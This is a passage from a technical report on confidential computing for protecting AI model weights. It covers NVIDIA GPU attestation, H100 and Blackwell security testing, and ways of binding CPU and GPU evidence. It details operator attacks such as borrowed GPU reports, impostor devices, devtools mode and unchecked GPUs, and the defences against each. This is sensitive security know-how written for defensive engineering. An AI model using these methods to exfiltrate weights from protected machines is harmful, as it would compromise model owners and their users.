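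Many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, a system that starts and supervises programs across many machines. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a session inside a confidential VM and read its data with an ordinary management command, without exploiting any flaw. Their design measures the AI program itself with a kernel module, releases keys only to that program, and disables the kernel's memory-dumping features. An owner who doesn't want to go that far can approve only images that don't allow such sessions.

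An owner can recognise a machine it has dealt with before, because the quote's header contains an identifier that stays the same across quotes from one platform, and most AMD reports identify the chip. But neither the quote nor an AMD report shows which building the machine is in or who can open its case. Intel's documentation index lists a separate scheme from December 2025, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for establishing who physically controls the hardware.

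No field in Intel's quote describes a GPU. A VM can produce the same measurements whether its GPU is in confidential mode, in ordinary mode or missing, unless the approved software checks the GPU and records the result. AMD's report shows whether the platform has enabled Trusted I/O, a feature that lets approved devices reach a VM's private memory directly, but it doesn't describe the devices' firmware or settings. To check the GPU's firmware and settings, the verifier needs a report that the GPU has signed with its own key.

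## What the GPU signs

An NVIDIA GPU signs its reports with a key that it derives from a fused secret and its current firmware. This key is different from the device identity key, which is permanently stored in the GPU's fuses. According to Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, NVIDIA destroys all other copies of the identity key's private half during manufacture.

### From the fuses to the signing key

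Several small processors inside the GPU run NVIDIA's firmware and manage the chip. As the GPU starts, it checks NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before running it. The firmware for one of these processors, the GPU System Processor (GSP), comes with the driver in the confidential VM. The driver places it in memory that the host can alter, so the GPU copies it and checks the signature before running it. NVIDIA has published little about this sequence, so Gu and colleagues worked out much of it by intercepting the driver's messages.

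During start-up, the GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of the firmware to produce the attestation key, which signs the reports. Changing the measured firmware therefore changes the key. Nertney writes that the GPU repeats the derivation at every full reset. The identity key then signs a certificate for the new public key.

Gu and colleagues couldn't establish which processor signs the report, because an NVIDIA talk and the company's patents name different ones. They argue that which one signs doesn't affect security, since both processors are inside the protected boundary.

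### Five certificates

The chain from NVIDIA down to a report has five keys, each with its own certificate:

NVIDIA's root key → the model key → the provisioner key → the device identity key → the attestation key → the report

The verifier reads the certificates for the last two keys from the GPU and gets the other three from the driver. A tampered driver could supply a false root certificate, so the verifier uses its own copy of the root instead. It then checks each signature in the chain and queries an online status service to see whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.

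These checks show that the GPU is genuine, but the verifier still has to read the report to learn which firmware the GPU is running and which mode it is in.

### The report and NVIDIA's manifests

The verifier sends a nonce, and the GPU includes it in the signed report. The report has 64 measurement records, each containing a hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. A separate block of data identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, which is the start-up firmware stored in flash memory on the GPU board.

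The verifier uses those version numbers to download two Reference Integrity Manifests, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. NVIDIA publishes and signs these lists of accepted measurements. Each manifest has its own certificate chain, which the verifier completes with a second root certificate it already holds. Once the signatures pass, the verifier compares the records in the report with the values the manifests allow. If any value doesn't match, the check fails because the GPU isn't in the expected state.

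An owner can calculate the expected measurements of its own VM image, as in the example of the changed kernel, but for the GPU it relies on the expected measurements NVIDIA provides. Most of the GPU firmware is closed, so the owner also has to trust NVIDIA about what the firmware does.

The name of the driver manifest is also misleading. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports that the GPU still passed attestation after they loaded a modified NVIDIA driver. According to the reply, the "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. NVIDIA's attestation doesn't check the driver itself, which runs on the CPU.

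An altered driver could copy the plaintext weights and the link's keys to the host while the GPU still produced a flawless report, so the CPU's evidence has to cover the driver. The user in the thread suggested dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks data read from a disk against known hashes. If the measured start-up software fixes those hashes, changing the driver on the disk will either stop it from loading or change a register in the CPU's evidence.

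### The keys for the link

The driver and the GPU set up their encrypted link with the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices and exchanging keys with them. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method by which two parties can agree on a secret over a line that others can read. The result is a master secret, from which both sides derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic. Gu and colleagues list 44 of these keys on an H100:

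| Part of the GPU | Keys | Traffic the keys protect |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | 6 | Management commands and replies, small memory transfers, error reports |
| SEC2, a security processor | 6 | Signed commands, encrypted data, instructions to erase memory |
| Eight copy engines | 32 | Bulk data, including model weights |

Each copy engine has four keys because applications and the operating system each use a separate key for each direction. The encryption scheme, AES-GCM, also attaches a tag that reveals any change to the data. Both ends keep a count of the messages and feed it into the encryption, so if the host records a message and resends it later, the count no longer matches and decryption fails.

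The keys last only as long as the session. If the driver unloads, it destroys the keys, and the GPU can't start another session until a reset has erased its memory. This prevents the next user from finding the previous user's weights there. NVIDIA tells developers to run a small background program that keeps the driver loaded, because the driver could otherwise unload whenever the GPU is idle.

Long sessions can also weaken their encryption, because an attacker can keep collecting ciphertext made with the same key. NVIDIA (2025) recommends replacing the keys often, but according to the release notes for its 580 driver, key replacement isn't supported on Blackwell GPUs or in one of Hopper's multi-GPU modes. In that Hopper mode, the user has to shut down the confidential VM and launch it again to get new keys.

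### Whether session keys wait for attestation

Published accounts disagree about when the two sides get these keys. Asad and Grunseid write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) that the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. Edgeless Systems, a confidential-computing company, also says that key agreement follows successful verification.

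NVIDIA's own account gives the opposite order. According to Nertney, loading the driver triggers the VM's first real communication with the GPU, and the VM and GPU then set up a secure session. Nertney counts fetching the attestation report as part of that setup, which may be why other writers have merged the two steps.

According to an answer in the forum thread *Why SPDM session must be established before GSP-RM boots*, the session must exist before the GSP's main firmware starts because the CPU encrypts every later start-up command to the GPU. The verifier checks the GPU's measurements after start-up has finished. Gu and colleagues also place the session before the main firmware, although another passage in their paper reverses those two steps. Neither order requires a verifier to check the GPU before the session keys are set up.

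The session keys exist before attestation, so an encrypted link alone doesn't show that the GPU is safe to use. The VM may be exchanging encrypted messages with a GPU that has outdated firmware or is in the wrong mode. The model owner should therefore hold back the key to the weights until the verifier has approved the GPU's report.

### Setting the GPU to READY

In full confidential mode, the GPU driver refuses all workloads until software in the VM sets what NVIDIA calls the GPU-Ready bit. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing definitions* describe the ready state as one in which "client requests are accepted". NVIDIA's attestation software can set the bit after a successful check, but a user in the VM can also set it by hand.

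The bit records a decision made inside the VM, and altered software could set it without checking anything, so a remote owner shouldn't treat it as evidence. The owner can rely on this step only if the CPU's measurements show that the VM is running software that checks the report before setting the bit.

The host chooses which of three modes an H100 runs in: off, on or devtools. Devtools mode keeps the link encrypted but opens the data paths that developers need to study a program's performance. Changing the mode requires a reset.

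In devtools mode, the ready bit is already set when the GPU starts. NVIDIA lists this as a known issue and says attestation will identify the mode and fail. An owner whose software checks only the ready bit could send its weights to a GPU in devtools mode.

### NVIDIA's verifier or a local one

The owner can have NVIDIA check the report or run a verifier inside the VM. NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service works as follows, in Nertney's 2023 description:

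1. Software in the VM generates a nonce of at least 128 bits and asks the GPU for a report containing it.
2. The software sends the report, the certificates and the nonce to NVIDIA over an encrypted connection.
3. The service rejects a nonce it has already seen from that GPU, then checks the certificates, their revocation status and the report's signature.
4. It fetches the manifest, checks the manifest's signature and revocation status, and compares the measurements.
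5. It applies a policy, which may tolerate some known mismatches.
6. It returns a signed token with an expiry time. The relying party checks the signature and applies its own policy.

In the third step's nonce check, each server stores used nonces for 24 hours but doesn't share them with other servers, so a second server might accept a report that the first would reject. The nonce in this sequence also comes from inside the VM. A model owner that wants fresh evidence should choose the nonce itself and confirm that the result contains it.

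A local verifier performs much the same checks inside the VM. Gu and colleagues describe one that still contacts NVIDIA for revocation data and manifests. Nertney offers local verification for sites with no outside connection, but warns that somebody may have tampered with the verifier and that stored revocation data may be out of date. If the data is out of date, a GPU whose certificate NVIDIA recently revoked could still pass.

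A remote owner has more reason to worry about tampering, because the local verifier runs on the operator's machine, which it also checks. The owner can rely on its result only if the CPU's evidence covers the verifier's code. NVIDIA's service runs elsewhere and signs its result, so the VM can't change the result without invalidating the signature. The owner already trusts NVIDIA for the GPU, its firmware and the manifests, so using NVIDIA's verifier requires little additional trust, although an outage at NVIDIA could stop the owner from approving new machines. NVIDIA now says the service checks the CPU's evidence together with the GPU's. The owner still has to make sure that the operator hasn't taken the GPU's report from another machine.

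### Testing the H100's defences

Most of what outsiders know about the GPU's defences comes from Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University. Their test server had AMD processors and eight H100s, but its software didn't support confidential mode across several GPUs, so they assigned a single H100 to a VM protected by SEV-SNP. They modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to record what passed between the VM and the GPU, and observed the closed-source software indirectly through the libraries it called.

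One experiment tested the firewall that blocks the host from accessing the GPU's control registers. A program read the registers' entire 16-megabyte address range in 4-byte steps, about 4.2 million reads.

| Result of the read | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |
| Zero | The remainder | 99.78% |

The 0.02% amounts to 1,042 fields. NVIDIA leaves some registers open so that operators can manage the hardware, but it hasn't published what most of them do. Gu and colleagues asked the company to explain the exposed fields and why operators need them. The experiment only read the registers, so it doesn't show whether the host could change settings by writing to them. A zero is also ambiguous, because the firewall returns it for both hidden registers and unused addresses.

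The researchers then examined six routes that data takes between the VM and the GPU. On the route for management commands, the driver encrypts the contents of each command but leaves the headers readable in shared memory. The headers include a sequence number, the command's length in blocks and pointers to the next item in the queue. For longer commands, the length often reveals the type. By changing the pointers, a malicious host might make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands, even though it couldn't read or forge them.

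They also found a timing leak. They recorded 4,394 memory transfers through the GSP over the life of one VM. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so a host that timed the commands could estimate how much data was moving.

Two other weaknesses involve SEC2, which can decrypt data but can't encrypt it. The host can read the commands that make SEC2 erase GPU memory, though it can't alter them without invalidating their signatures. The host can also change the unprotected signal that SEC2 sends when it finishes. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the exposed queue data and hiding the timing differences. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA before publication.

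None of these experiments recovered a model's weights or a user's prompts. The remaining gap is CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, because the weights travel through it and the relevant parts are closed source. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA obtain the copy engines' keys, but they rated the security of that route as unknown and inferred part of how it works.

Asad and Grunseid provide some evidence about the same route on a newer B200. While they copied 8.25 gibibytes from the GPU to the VM, the decryption library processed 8.44 gibibytes, which suggests that CUDA encrypts bulk data coming out of the GPU. They didn't test transfers into the GPU, the direction weights travel.

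### Several GPUs in one machine

Large models need several GPUs. These exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection, often through chips called NVSwitches. An attacker with physical access could tap these links just as they could tap PCIe.

In 2023, Nertney described a design for the H100 in which GPUs would encrypt data before sending it to one another. NVIDIA later dropped that encryption to improve speed. Protected PCIe, the mode it released for Hopper (the H100's generation), assigns eight GPUs and four switches to a single confidential VM. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but not between GPUs. NVIDIA extended attestation in this mode to cover the switches as well as the GPUs.

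The reply in another forum thread, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, confirms that a physical attack could expose data on NVLink. It adds that NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker may struggle to obtain equipment that can decode the traffic. This offers some protection against a casual thief, but little against a well-funded operator with unlimited time alone with the server.

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, has encryption circuits for NVLink, but the software to use them came later. In August 2025, NVIDIA's release notes still limited each confidential VM to one Blackwell GPU. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later reported running eight B200s with full NVLink encryption on the 590 driver. NVIDIA now lists support for up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs.

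Direct GPU access to the VM's private memory has taken even longer to arrive. NVIDIA had described a method for Blackwell that needs no bounce buffer, but Gu and colleagues found from the 590 driver's release notes that both Hopper and Blackwell still used one. Linux added initial support for the newer method in version 6.19, in February 2026. With this method, trusted software on the CPU side checks the GPU's identity and measurements and passes the evidence to the VM, which makes the final decision on whether to admit the GPU.

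Rubin, the next generation, extends the protection to a whole rack. According to *Nvidia Rubin's rack-scale encryption signals a turning point for enterprise AI security* (2026), the Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA announced in January, encrypts every bus across 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, including all NVLink connections.

### Whether the GPU's memory is encrypted

The H100 keeps the weights in plaintext in its memory, behind a firewall, even though the link to it is encrypted.

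Sources conflict on whether the B200 encrypts its memory. Asad and Grunseid write that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but they assumed the security guarantees and measured only performance. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes mention memory encryption for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU with external memory chips, but not for the B200. The B200 therefore probably protects its memory with access control, as the H100 does.

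| GPU | Largest confidential setup | Traffic between GPUs | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 (Hopper) | Eight GPUs, in Protected PCIe mode | Unencrypted | Access-controlled, unencrypted |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | Eight GPUs | Encrypted | Access-controlled, probably unencrypted |
| RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | One GPU, as of August 2025 | None | Encrypted between the GPU and its memory chips |
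| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs | Encrypted | Access-controlled; encryption unclear |

### The running cost on Blackwell

Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai compared confidential mode with ordinary mode on a server with Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs. Each pair of runs used the same hardware, disks and model, so only the protection changed.

| Workload | Throughput lost in confidential mode |
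|---|---|
| One GPU, patched software | About 1%, and 6.5% in the worst case |
| Four GPUs, long replies | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, long replies | About 3% |
| One GPU, unpatched software | 34% to 39% |
| Eight GPUs, training | 10% to 13% |

The GPU calculates at nearly full speed because it works on plaintext, but communication with the CPU causes a delay. Each task that the CPU sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, and generating a single token (a word or part of a word) can take well over a hundred tasks. Software that bundles the tasks together avoids most of the delay.

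The unpatched software lost so much speed because confidential mode made it wait for each new token to be copied back to the CPU before starting the next step. NVIDIA's patches move this copying to a separate worker, so the GPU can keep calculating.

With several GPUs, encryption also reduces NVLink bandwidth by about 10% to 18%, which explains the larger slowdown in training. The slowdown is also larger when replies are short, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing the prompt, and that phase then takes up more of the total time. With 256-token replies, the eight-GPU server lost about 14% of its throughput.

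NVIDIA ran its own comparison on the B300 with a 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. Throughput fell by between 1% and 7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. Both sets of figures come from companies with an interest in confidential computing, but they broadly agree, and Asad and Grunseid also published the unflattering results for unpatched software.

Loading the weights slows down much more than running the model. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted transfers to a GPU at 3.5 to 10 gigabytes a second in different tests, compared with about 52 in ordinary mode. At those rates, filling a B200's 183 gigabytes of usable memory would take 18 to 52 seconds instead of about 4. This delay recurs each time the owner loads the model. Attestation normally happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't delay individual requests.

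## What fails when only one device is checked

In normal operation, the weights are in plaintext both in the confidential VM's private memory, where software decrypts them, and in the GPU's own memory while the model runs. The CPU's evidence covers the VM's memory, and the GPU's evidence covers its own. An owner who checks only one device, or only some of the GPUs, may send the key to a machine whose operator can read the weights in the unchecked memory.

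| What the owner checks | What passes | What is exposed | Check that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU only, with the GPU in ordinary mode | An approved VM on a patched CPU | Weights in shared memory, on PCIe and in GPU memory | GPU attestation, including the mode |
| CPU only, with the GPU in devtools mode | The same | Weights in GPU memory, through the paths that profiling needs | GPU attestation, because the ready bit is already set |
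| CPU only, with old GPU firmware | The same | Weights in GPU memory, if the firmware has a usable flaw | A minimum firmware version |
| CPU only, with an impostor device | The same | All the weights that the VM sends | The certificate chain up to NVIDIA's root |
| GPU only | A genuine GPU in confidential mode | The key and the weights, in an ordinary VM's memory | CPU attestation |
| CPU and GPU, separately | Two genuine reports from two machines | Weights on the unprotected side of the machine that gets the key | Binding |
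| CPU and one GPU of eight | An approved VM and one genuine GPU | Up to seven eighths of the weights | A report from every GPU and switch, and a count |

### Checking only the CPU

If the verifier accepts the CPU's quote but nobody checks the GPU, the key arrives in the VM's private memory and the software decrypts the weights there, where the host can't read them. The driver then sends the weights to whatever device the host has attached.

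If only the CPU is checked, the GPU may be in ordinary mode. The driver then copies the weights unencrypted into shared memory, where the host can read them. From there they cross PCIe in plaintext into GPU memory, which the host can also reach. The weights stay in GPU memory longest, and *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), a design for running confidential VMs under Kubernetes, calls it the one location where the hardware doesn't protect plaintext if confidential mode is off. But the weights are also exposed in shared memory and on the PCIe link each time the model loads.

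Devtools mode is easier to miss, because the link is still encrypted and the weights are exposed only once they reach the GPU's memory.

If the GPU runs old firmware, the weights are released to a card whose defences may have a known flaw. The GPU's own start-up check doesn't prevent this. Red Hat (2026), a software company that sells a system for confidential containers, explains that the check verifies that the firmware is authentic, and an old version signed by NVIDIA still is. Comparing measurements may not catch the problem either, because the verifier looks up the manifest for whichever version the GPU reports. An old version can therefore match its own manifest unless NVIDIA has withdrawn it, so the owner needs to set a minimum acceptable version. The operator can use old firmware mostly in the VBIOS, because the GSP's firmware comes with the VM image that the owner chose.

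An impostor is a device, or software in the hypervisor, that imitates a GPU. It can complete a Diffie-Hellman exchange as well as a real GPU can. The link would then encrypt everything correctly, but the attacker would hold the keys at the other end. Answering the driver's start-up commands convincingly would take a lot of engineering, but the impostor wouldn't have to run the model, because the attacker only needs to receive the weights.

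A well-built guest can stop all four of these. Before loading any weights, its software requests a report from the GPU with a fresh nonce, checks the certificate chain up to NVIDIA's root, and refuses to continue unless the mode and firmware are acceptable. This rejects an impostor, because NVIDIA never certified its key, and a GPU in ordinary or devtools mode. It also rejects old firmware if the guest image includes a minimum version. If the CPU's measurements cover this software, a remote owner who looks only at the CPU's quote can know that the guest has checked the GPU.

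The check on old firmware is the weakest of the four. The owner fixes the minimum version when building the image, so the guest will keep accepting a version in which NVIDIA later finds a flaw. A remote verifier can raise the minimum the same day. The guest also connects to the network through the host, which can block its requests for revocation data, so the guest's software must refuse the GPU when it gets no answer. The software must also repeat the checks after every GPU reset, because the driver then sets up a new session.

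A GPU can end up in the wrong state even when the operator means no harm. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, part of its reference design, tells operators to plan for GPU resets and for firmware that drifts from the approved version. Under the design, the launch, the attestation or the key release should fail if the GPU isn't in the required mode.

### Checking only the GPU

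If the owner checks only the GPU, the attestation report can correctly show a genuine card with current firmware and confidential mode on, even though the key goes to software in an ordinary VM. That software decrypts the weights in memory that the hypervisor can read. The driver then encrypts the weights again and sends them to the GPU, but by then the host may already have a copy.

Decrypting the weights in small pieces and erasing each piece after sending it wouldn't help much, because the host can pause the VM at any moment and copy its memory. Copying the 32-byte key would be enough, since the key has to be inside the VM during decryption and the operator already has the encrypted file.

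Some operators want GPU protection alone because they have no CPU protection. One example is *Enclave key generation + OIDC discovery for NRAS*, issue 135 in nvtrust, NVIDIA's public repository of attestation software. Its author wants to protect proprietary weights on H100 and B200 machines that several customers share, and describes the set-up as "GPU-only CC (no CPU TEE on current infrastructure)". NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) checks the GPU, and Amazon's key management service holds the keys. The author asks for a way to run inference without exposing anything in the host's memory, and hopes GPU protection will eventually be "as simple as Nitro Enclaves", Amazon's isolated VMs.

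OIDC discovery is a standard way for one online service to find the keys another uses to sign its tokens. Amazon's key service could use it to check NVIDIA's tokens directly. By itself, this would automate the mistake of checking only the GPU, since the key service would confirm that the GPU was genuine and then send the key to an ordinary VM.

Generating a key inside the GPU is more promising. If the GPU could also decrypt the weights, the CPU would handle only ciphertext, as in the alternative that Pattern Labs and Anthropic sketched. NVIDIA's current GPUs leave that decryption to the VM.

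Model owners that can rent whole servers have another option, NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal, which launched on 21 October 2026 according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. It lets frontier model developers run sensitive work on dedicated servers owned by cloud providers or other companies. In NVIDIA's documentation, the tenant controls the host and its complete software stack, and the tenant's host software and administrators "remain trusted".

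Letting the model owner run the host avoids the risk of a hostile hypervisor. This suits an AI lab that rents a server for itself, but not a bank that runs somebody else's model on its own host. The company that owns the server still has physical access to it. NVIDIA's product page places that company outside the trusted boundary but doesn't explain how the CPU's memory is protected from the company.

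### Two genuine reports from different machines

An owner can check both a CPU and a GPU and still lose the weights if the two are in different servers. Suppose the operator has two servers, A and B. Server A runs the approved confidential VM, but its GPU is in ordinary mode. Server B has a genuine H100 in confidential mode. The verifier sends a nonce, and the operator obtains a quote from A's CPU and a report from B's GPU, each containing that nonce.

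Both signatures are valid and all the measurements match. The key broker sends the key to the VM on server A, which decrypts the weights in private memory and loads them onto A's unprotected GPU. The weights are then readable in the same places as when nobody checks the GPU. The nonce doesn't prevent this, because the operator can pass it to every machine it controls.

The operator could also reverse the roles, running an ordinary VM next to the protected GPU on server B and using server A only to supply the quote. This works if the broker sends the key to whoever submitted the two reports, because the key then arrives in the ordinary VM on B, where the host can read it. It fails if the broker encrypts the key with the public key named in A's quote, because only the sound VM on A can decrypt it.

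The first version is harder to carry out if the approved software on A collects the GPU's report and sends it over a connection that ends inside the VM. The operator then can't just attach a report from elsewhere, and needs an impostor device in server A that forwards the guest's request to the GPU in server B and passes back the answer. The guest would receive a genuine report with the right nonce, so the guest also needs proof that the GPU that signed the report is the one at the other end of its encrypted link. The 2025 physical attack TEE.fail showed that borrowed GPU evidence is a practical danger.

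Putting both results in one document doesn't by itself show that the CPU and GPU are in the same machine. Intel's guide to GPU attestation (Intel, 2026) describes a service called Trust Authority that accepts evidence from a confidential VM and from NVIDIA GPUs in one request. Intel's software collects the two kinds of evidence independently. Intel verifies the CPU's part, NVIDIA verifies the GPU's part, and the owner gets back one signed token containing both results. The guide allows the GPU to be "local or remote", so the devices may be in different machines even if both pass.

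### One GPU of eight

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 640 gigabytes and can't hold the model. A B200 has about 183 usable gigabytes, so the weights alone need at least six B200s. A server with eight has about 464 gigabytes left over for the data it processes.

If the software divides the weights evenly, each of the eight GPUs holds 125 gigabytes. A verifier that checks only one GPU leaves 875 gigabytes of plaintext weights, or 87.5% of the model, in the memory of unchecked GPUs.

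Leaving even one GPU unchecked puts both the weights and user data at risk. Operators often split a model across eight GPUs by cutting every layer into eight parts. Each GPU multiplies by its own part, and the GPUs combine their results before starting the next layer. A single unprotected GPU would therefore hold an eighth of every layer and receive intermediate results from every user's request.

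The operator needs more than an eighth of each layer to have a working model, but may be able to collect the rest. The host sets the order in which the GPUs appear to the VM, and the software may use that order to assign a part of each layer to each card. An operator with one unprotected card could restart the VM eight times, put the card in a different position each time, and save a different eighth on each run. This would work only if the verifier approved every restart and missed the unprotected card each time. Software can also let GPUs read each other's memory over NVLink, so an unprotected card might be able to read the weights on other cards directly.

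NVIDIA's list of supported platforms for confidential containers requires the operator to configure every GPU on the host for confidential computing and assign all of them to one VM. A remote owner needs evidence that the operator did this, because a dishonest operator might not.

An owner using Intel's request format could miss a GPU. One request can include reports from up to eight GPUs, and the token gives a result for each GPU as well as an overall pass or fail. The overall result covers only the GPUs in the request, so a request with one good GPU can pass even if the machine contains seven others. An owner who expects eight GPUs should require eight individual results with different device identifiers, in case someone submits the same GPU more than once.

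The switches need checking too, because in Hopper's multi-GPU mode they carry unencrypted data. With eight GPUs and four switches, the owner has twelve devices to check in addition to the CPU. The host could also attach a card that doesn't appear in any report, so the guest's software should load weights only onto GPUs that have passed the check.

### CENSUS's test on Google Cloud

*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes an attempt by CENSUS, a security company in Athens, to find out whether attestation could cover the CPU and the GPU consistently. The company tested this on Google Cloud servers with Intel processors and H100 GPUs, to which it had early access. It shared the first version of the paper with Google and Intel on 16 April 2025 and released a corrected version on 25 April.

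Intel's composite attestation didn't work on Google's machines at the time because of compatibility problems. CENSUS joined the two checks by hand, using a small server program inside the confidential VM:

1. The client sends a nonce to the program, which creates a new key pair and a certificate for it.
2. The program requests a TDX quote with the nonce and a hash of the certificate in REPORTDATA.
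3. The client checks the quote's signature, the measurements, the nonce and the hash.
4. The client opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the program is using the same certificate.
5. The program generates a second nonce. It confirms that the GPU is in confidential mode, out of devtools mode and ready, and then has NVIDIA's service check the GPU's report.
6. The client checks the resulting token against its own policy and uploads its workload over the same connection.

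The client checks the CPU first, so that it has reason to trust the program that then checks the GPU. It sends the workload only to the holder of the key named in the quote. These steps guard against an ordinary VM and a GPU in the wrong mode.

It deals less completely with reports from two machines. The client doesn't choose the GPU's nonce, so it has to trust the program to request a fresh report from the right GPU. That trust is reasonable only if the CPU's measurements cover the program and the driver, which they may not have done in CENSUS's set-up. A script installed the driver when the VM first started. In a separate test of the measurements, RTMR2, the register meant for the operating system, stayed at zero.

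CENSUS found that the attestation procedures generally worked. It correctly calculated the value of RTMR1 in advance and reproduced MRTD with a tool from Google. But Google hadn't published the source code of the firmware that MRTD measures, so a match showed that the VM had Google's firmware but not what the firmware did. CENSUS also rebuilt Intel's Quoting Enclave from source and got the published hash, but Intel offered no way to do the same for the TDX module.

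Several other findings concern whom the owner has to trust:

- The GPU's report doesn't vouch for the driver, as the answer on NVIDIA's forum also made clear.
- Intel keeps a copy of one of the secrets in each processor and can derive the machine's PCK from it. Intel could therefore alter a quote and sign it again without breaking the certificate chain. CENSUS considered this unlikely.
- An owner who uses Intel's verification service should compare the token with the original quote. Otherwise the owner is trusting the service instead of the hardware. CENSUS found a bug during its tests that illustrated the risk, and reported it to Intel.

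On the preview machines, a driver newer than the one in NVIDIA's instructions crashed the VM's kernel. CENSUS also couldn't turn on Multi-Instance GPU, which divides one GPU among several users, and didn't establish why.

CENSUS tested whether the checks worked but didn't try to defeat them with a borrowed report or a fake GPU. Its compatibility results come from one cloud provider's unreleased machines and quickly became outdated. Its findings about trust are more likely to remain valid because they depend on how Intel and NVIDIA designed their products.

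### Changes since the test

Composite attestation has since become a standard product feature. In a guide last updated in June 2026, Intel recommends it over checking the GPU alone, though its service still allows GPU-only checks. Intel supports H100 and B200 GPUs on customers' own hardware and at some cloud providers. An owner using one of these setups could replace much of CENSUS's hand-built procedure with one request.

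The combined service is less reliable because it depends on NVIDIA's attestation service. If NVIDIA's service is slow or unavailable, Intel doesn't issue a token, and the nonce may expire while the client waits. Intel now has an optional local verifier that avoids this call, but the verifier still needs NVIDIA's reference values and certificate status.

IT-Online's *Nvidia, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* reported in April 2026 that Google was previewing confidential VMs with newer GPUs, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, for customers who share its public cloud.

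Composite attestation doesn't change what each device signs, so an owner still has to count the GPUs and establish that they belong to the same machine as the CPU. NVIDIA's list of acceptance tests includes an unapproved guest image and a GPU in the wrong mode, and it uses a harmless sample key to confirm that an approved machine can obtain one. It has no test that combines reports from two servers or leaves a GPU out. An owner with two test servers could add both tests, using the same kind of sample key, before trusting the system with real weights.

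## How CPU and GPU evidence are joined

An owner with a valid CPU quote and a valid GPU report still needs proof that both came from the machine that will receive the key. Sending both devices the same nonce is the weakest way to join the two pieces of evidence. Stronger designs have the guest software check the GPU, put a hash of the GPU's evidence in the CPU's quote, or let the CPU's hardware control which device can reach the VM's memory.

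### A shared nonce

The verifier sends one nonce, and the CPU and GPU each include it in the evidence they sign. This stops the operator from pairing a new CPU quote with an old GPU report, but the operator can still send the nonce to a CPU and a GPU in different servers.

The examples in Intel's guide to its Trust Authority service go little further than this. The sample code passes the verifier's nonce to the program that collects the GPU reports and leaves the field for other data empty. In the sample composite token, the data that the VM supplied with its quote includes a nonce and a public key but no hash of the GPU's evidence, so the token doesn't tie the GPU to the VM.

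Intel calls the GPU's nonce value informational and advises against testing it in a policy. An owner can instead test a separate entry for each GPU, which records whether the nonce in that GPU's report matched the one in the request.

### A guest that checks its own GPU

A remote owner can look at the CPU's quote alone if the measured guest software checks the GPU before loading any weights.

To join the evidence from the two devices, the guest must confirm that the GPU that signed the report is the one at the other end of its encrypted link. It can do this because SPDM, the protocol that sets up the link, has the GPU sign the key exchange with a private key that has its own certificate. If the same key signed the report, or the certificates show that both keys belong to one GPU, the report describes the GPU at the other end of the link.

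This comparison defeats an impostor that forwards the guest's messages to a genuine GPU in another server. The impostor can relay the key exchange, but it can't change the messages without invalidating the signature, and it never obtains the keys. Only the genuine GPU can read any weights the impostor forwards afterwards. If the guest skips the comparison, the impostor can complete its own key exchange with the guest and use the genuine GPU only to get the report.

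With this method, the owner never sees the GPU's evidence, so it can't apply its own rules to that evidence or check later which firmware a GPU was running when it received the weights.

### A hash of the GPU evidence in the CPU quote

The guest can also send the GPU's evidence to the owner and have the CPU sign a hash of it. The hash goes into REPORTDATA, the 64-byte field that software in the VM fills in:

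`REPORTDATA = SHA-512(nonce || public key || hash of GPU evidence)`

Suppose the nonce and the public key are 32 bytes each and the guest hashes the GPU evidence with SHA-384, which gives 48 bytes. Together they form a 112-byte input. SHA-512 hashes it to 64 bytes, which fills the field exactly. AMD's REPORT_DATA field is the same size, so the method works there too.

1. The owner's verifier sends a nonce.
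2. The guest creates a temporary key pair. The private half stays in the VM's protected memory.
3. The guest passes the nonce to the GPU, collects the report and certificates, and hashes them.
4. The guest calculates REPORTDATA from the three values and requests a quote.
5. The guest sends the verifier the quote, the public key and the complete GPU evidence.
6. The verifier hashes the GPU evidence itself, recalculates REPORTDATA with the nonce it sent, and compares the result with the quote. It then checks the measurements of both devices as usual.

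The verifier's comparison catches most of the changes an operator might make:

| What the operator does | REPORTDATA |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Match |
| Replaces the GPU report with one from another server after the guest has made the quote | Fail, because the GPU hash differs |
| Replaces the public key with its own | Fail, because the key differs |
| Sends yesterday's quote and GPU report | Fail, because the nonce differs |
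| Feeds the guest a borrowed GPU report before the guest makes the quote | Match |

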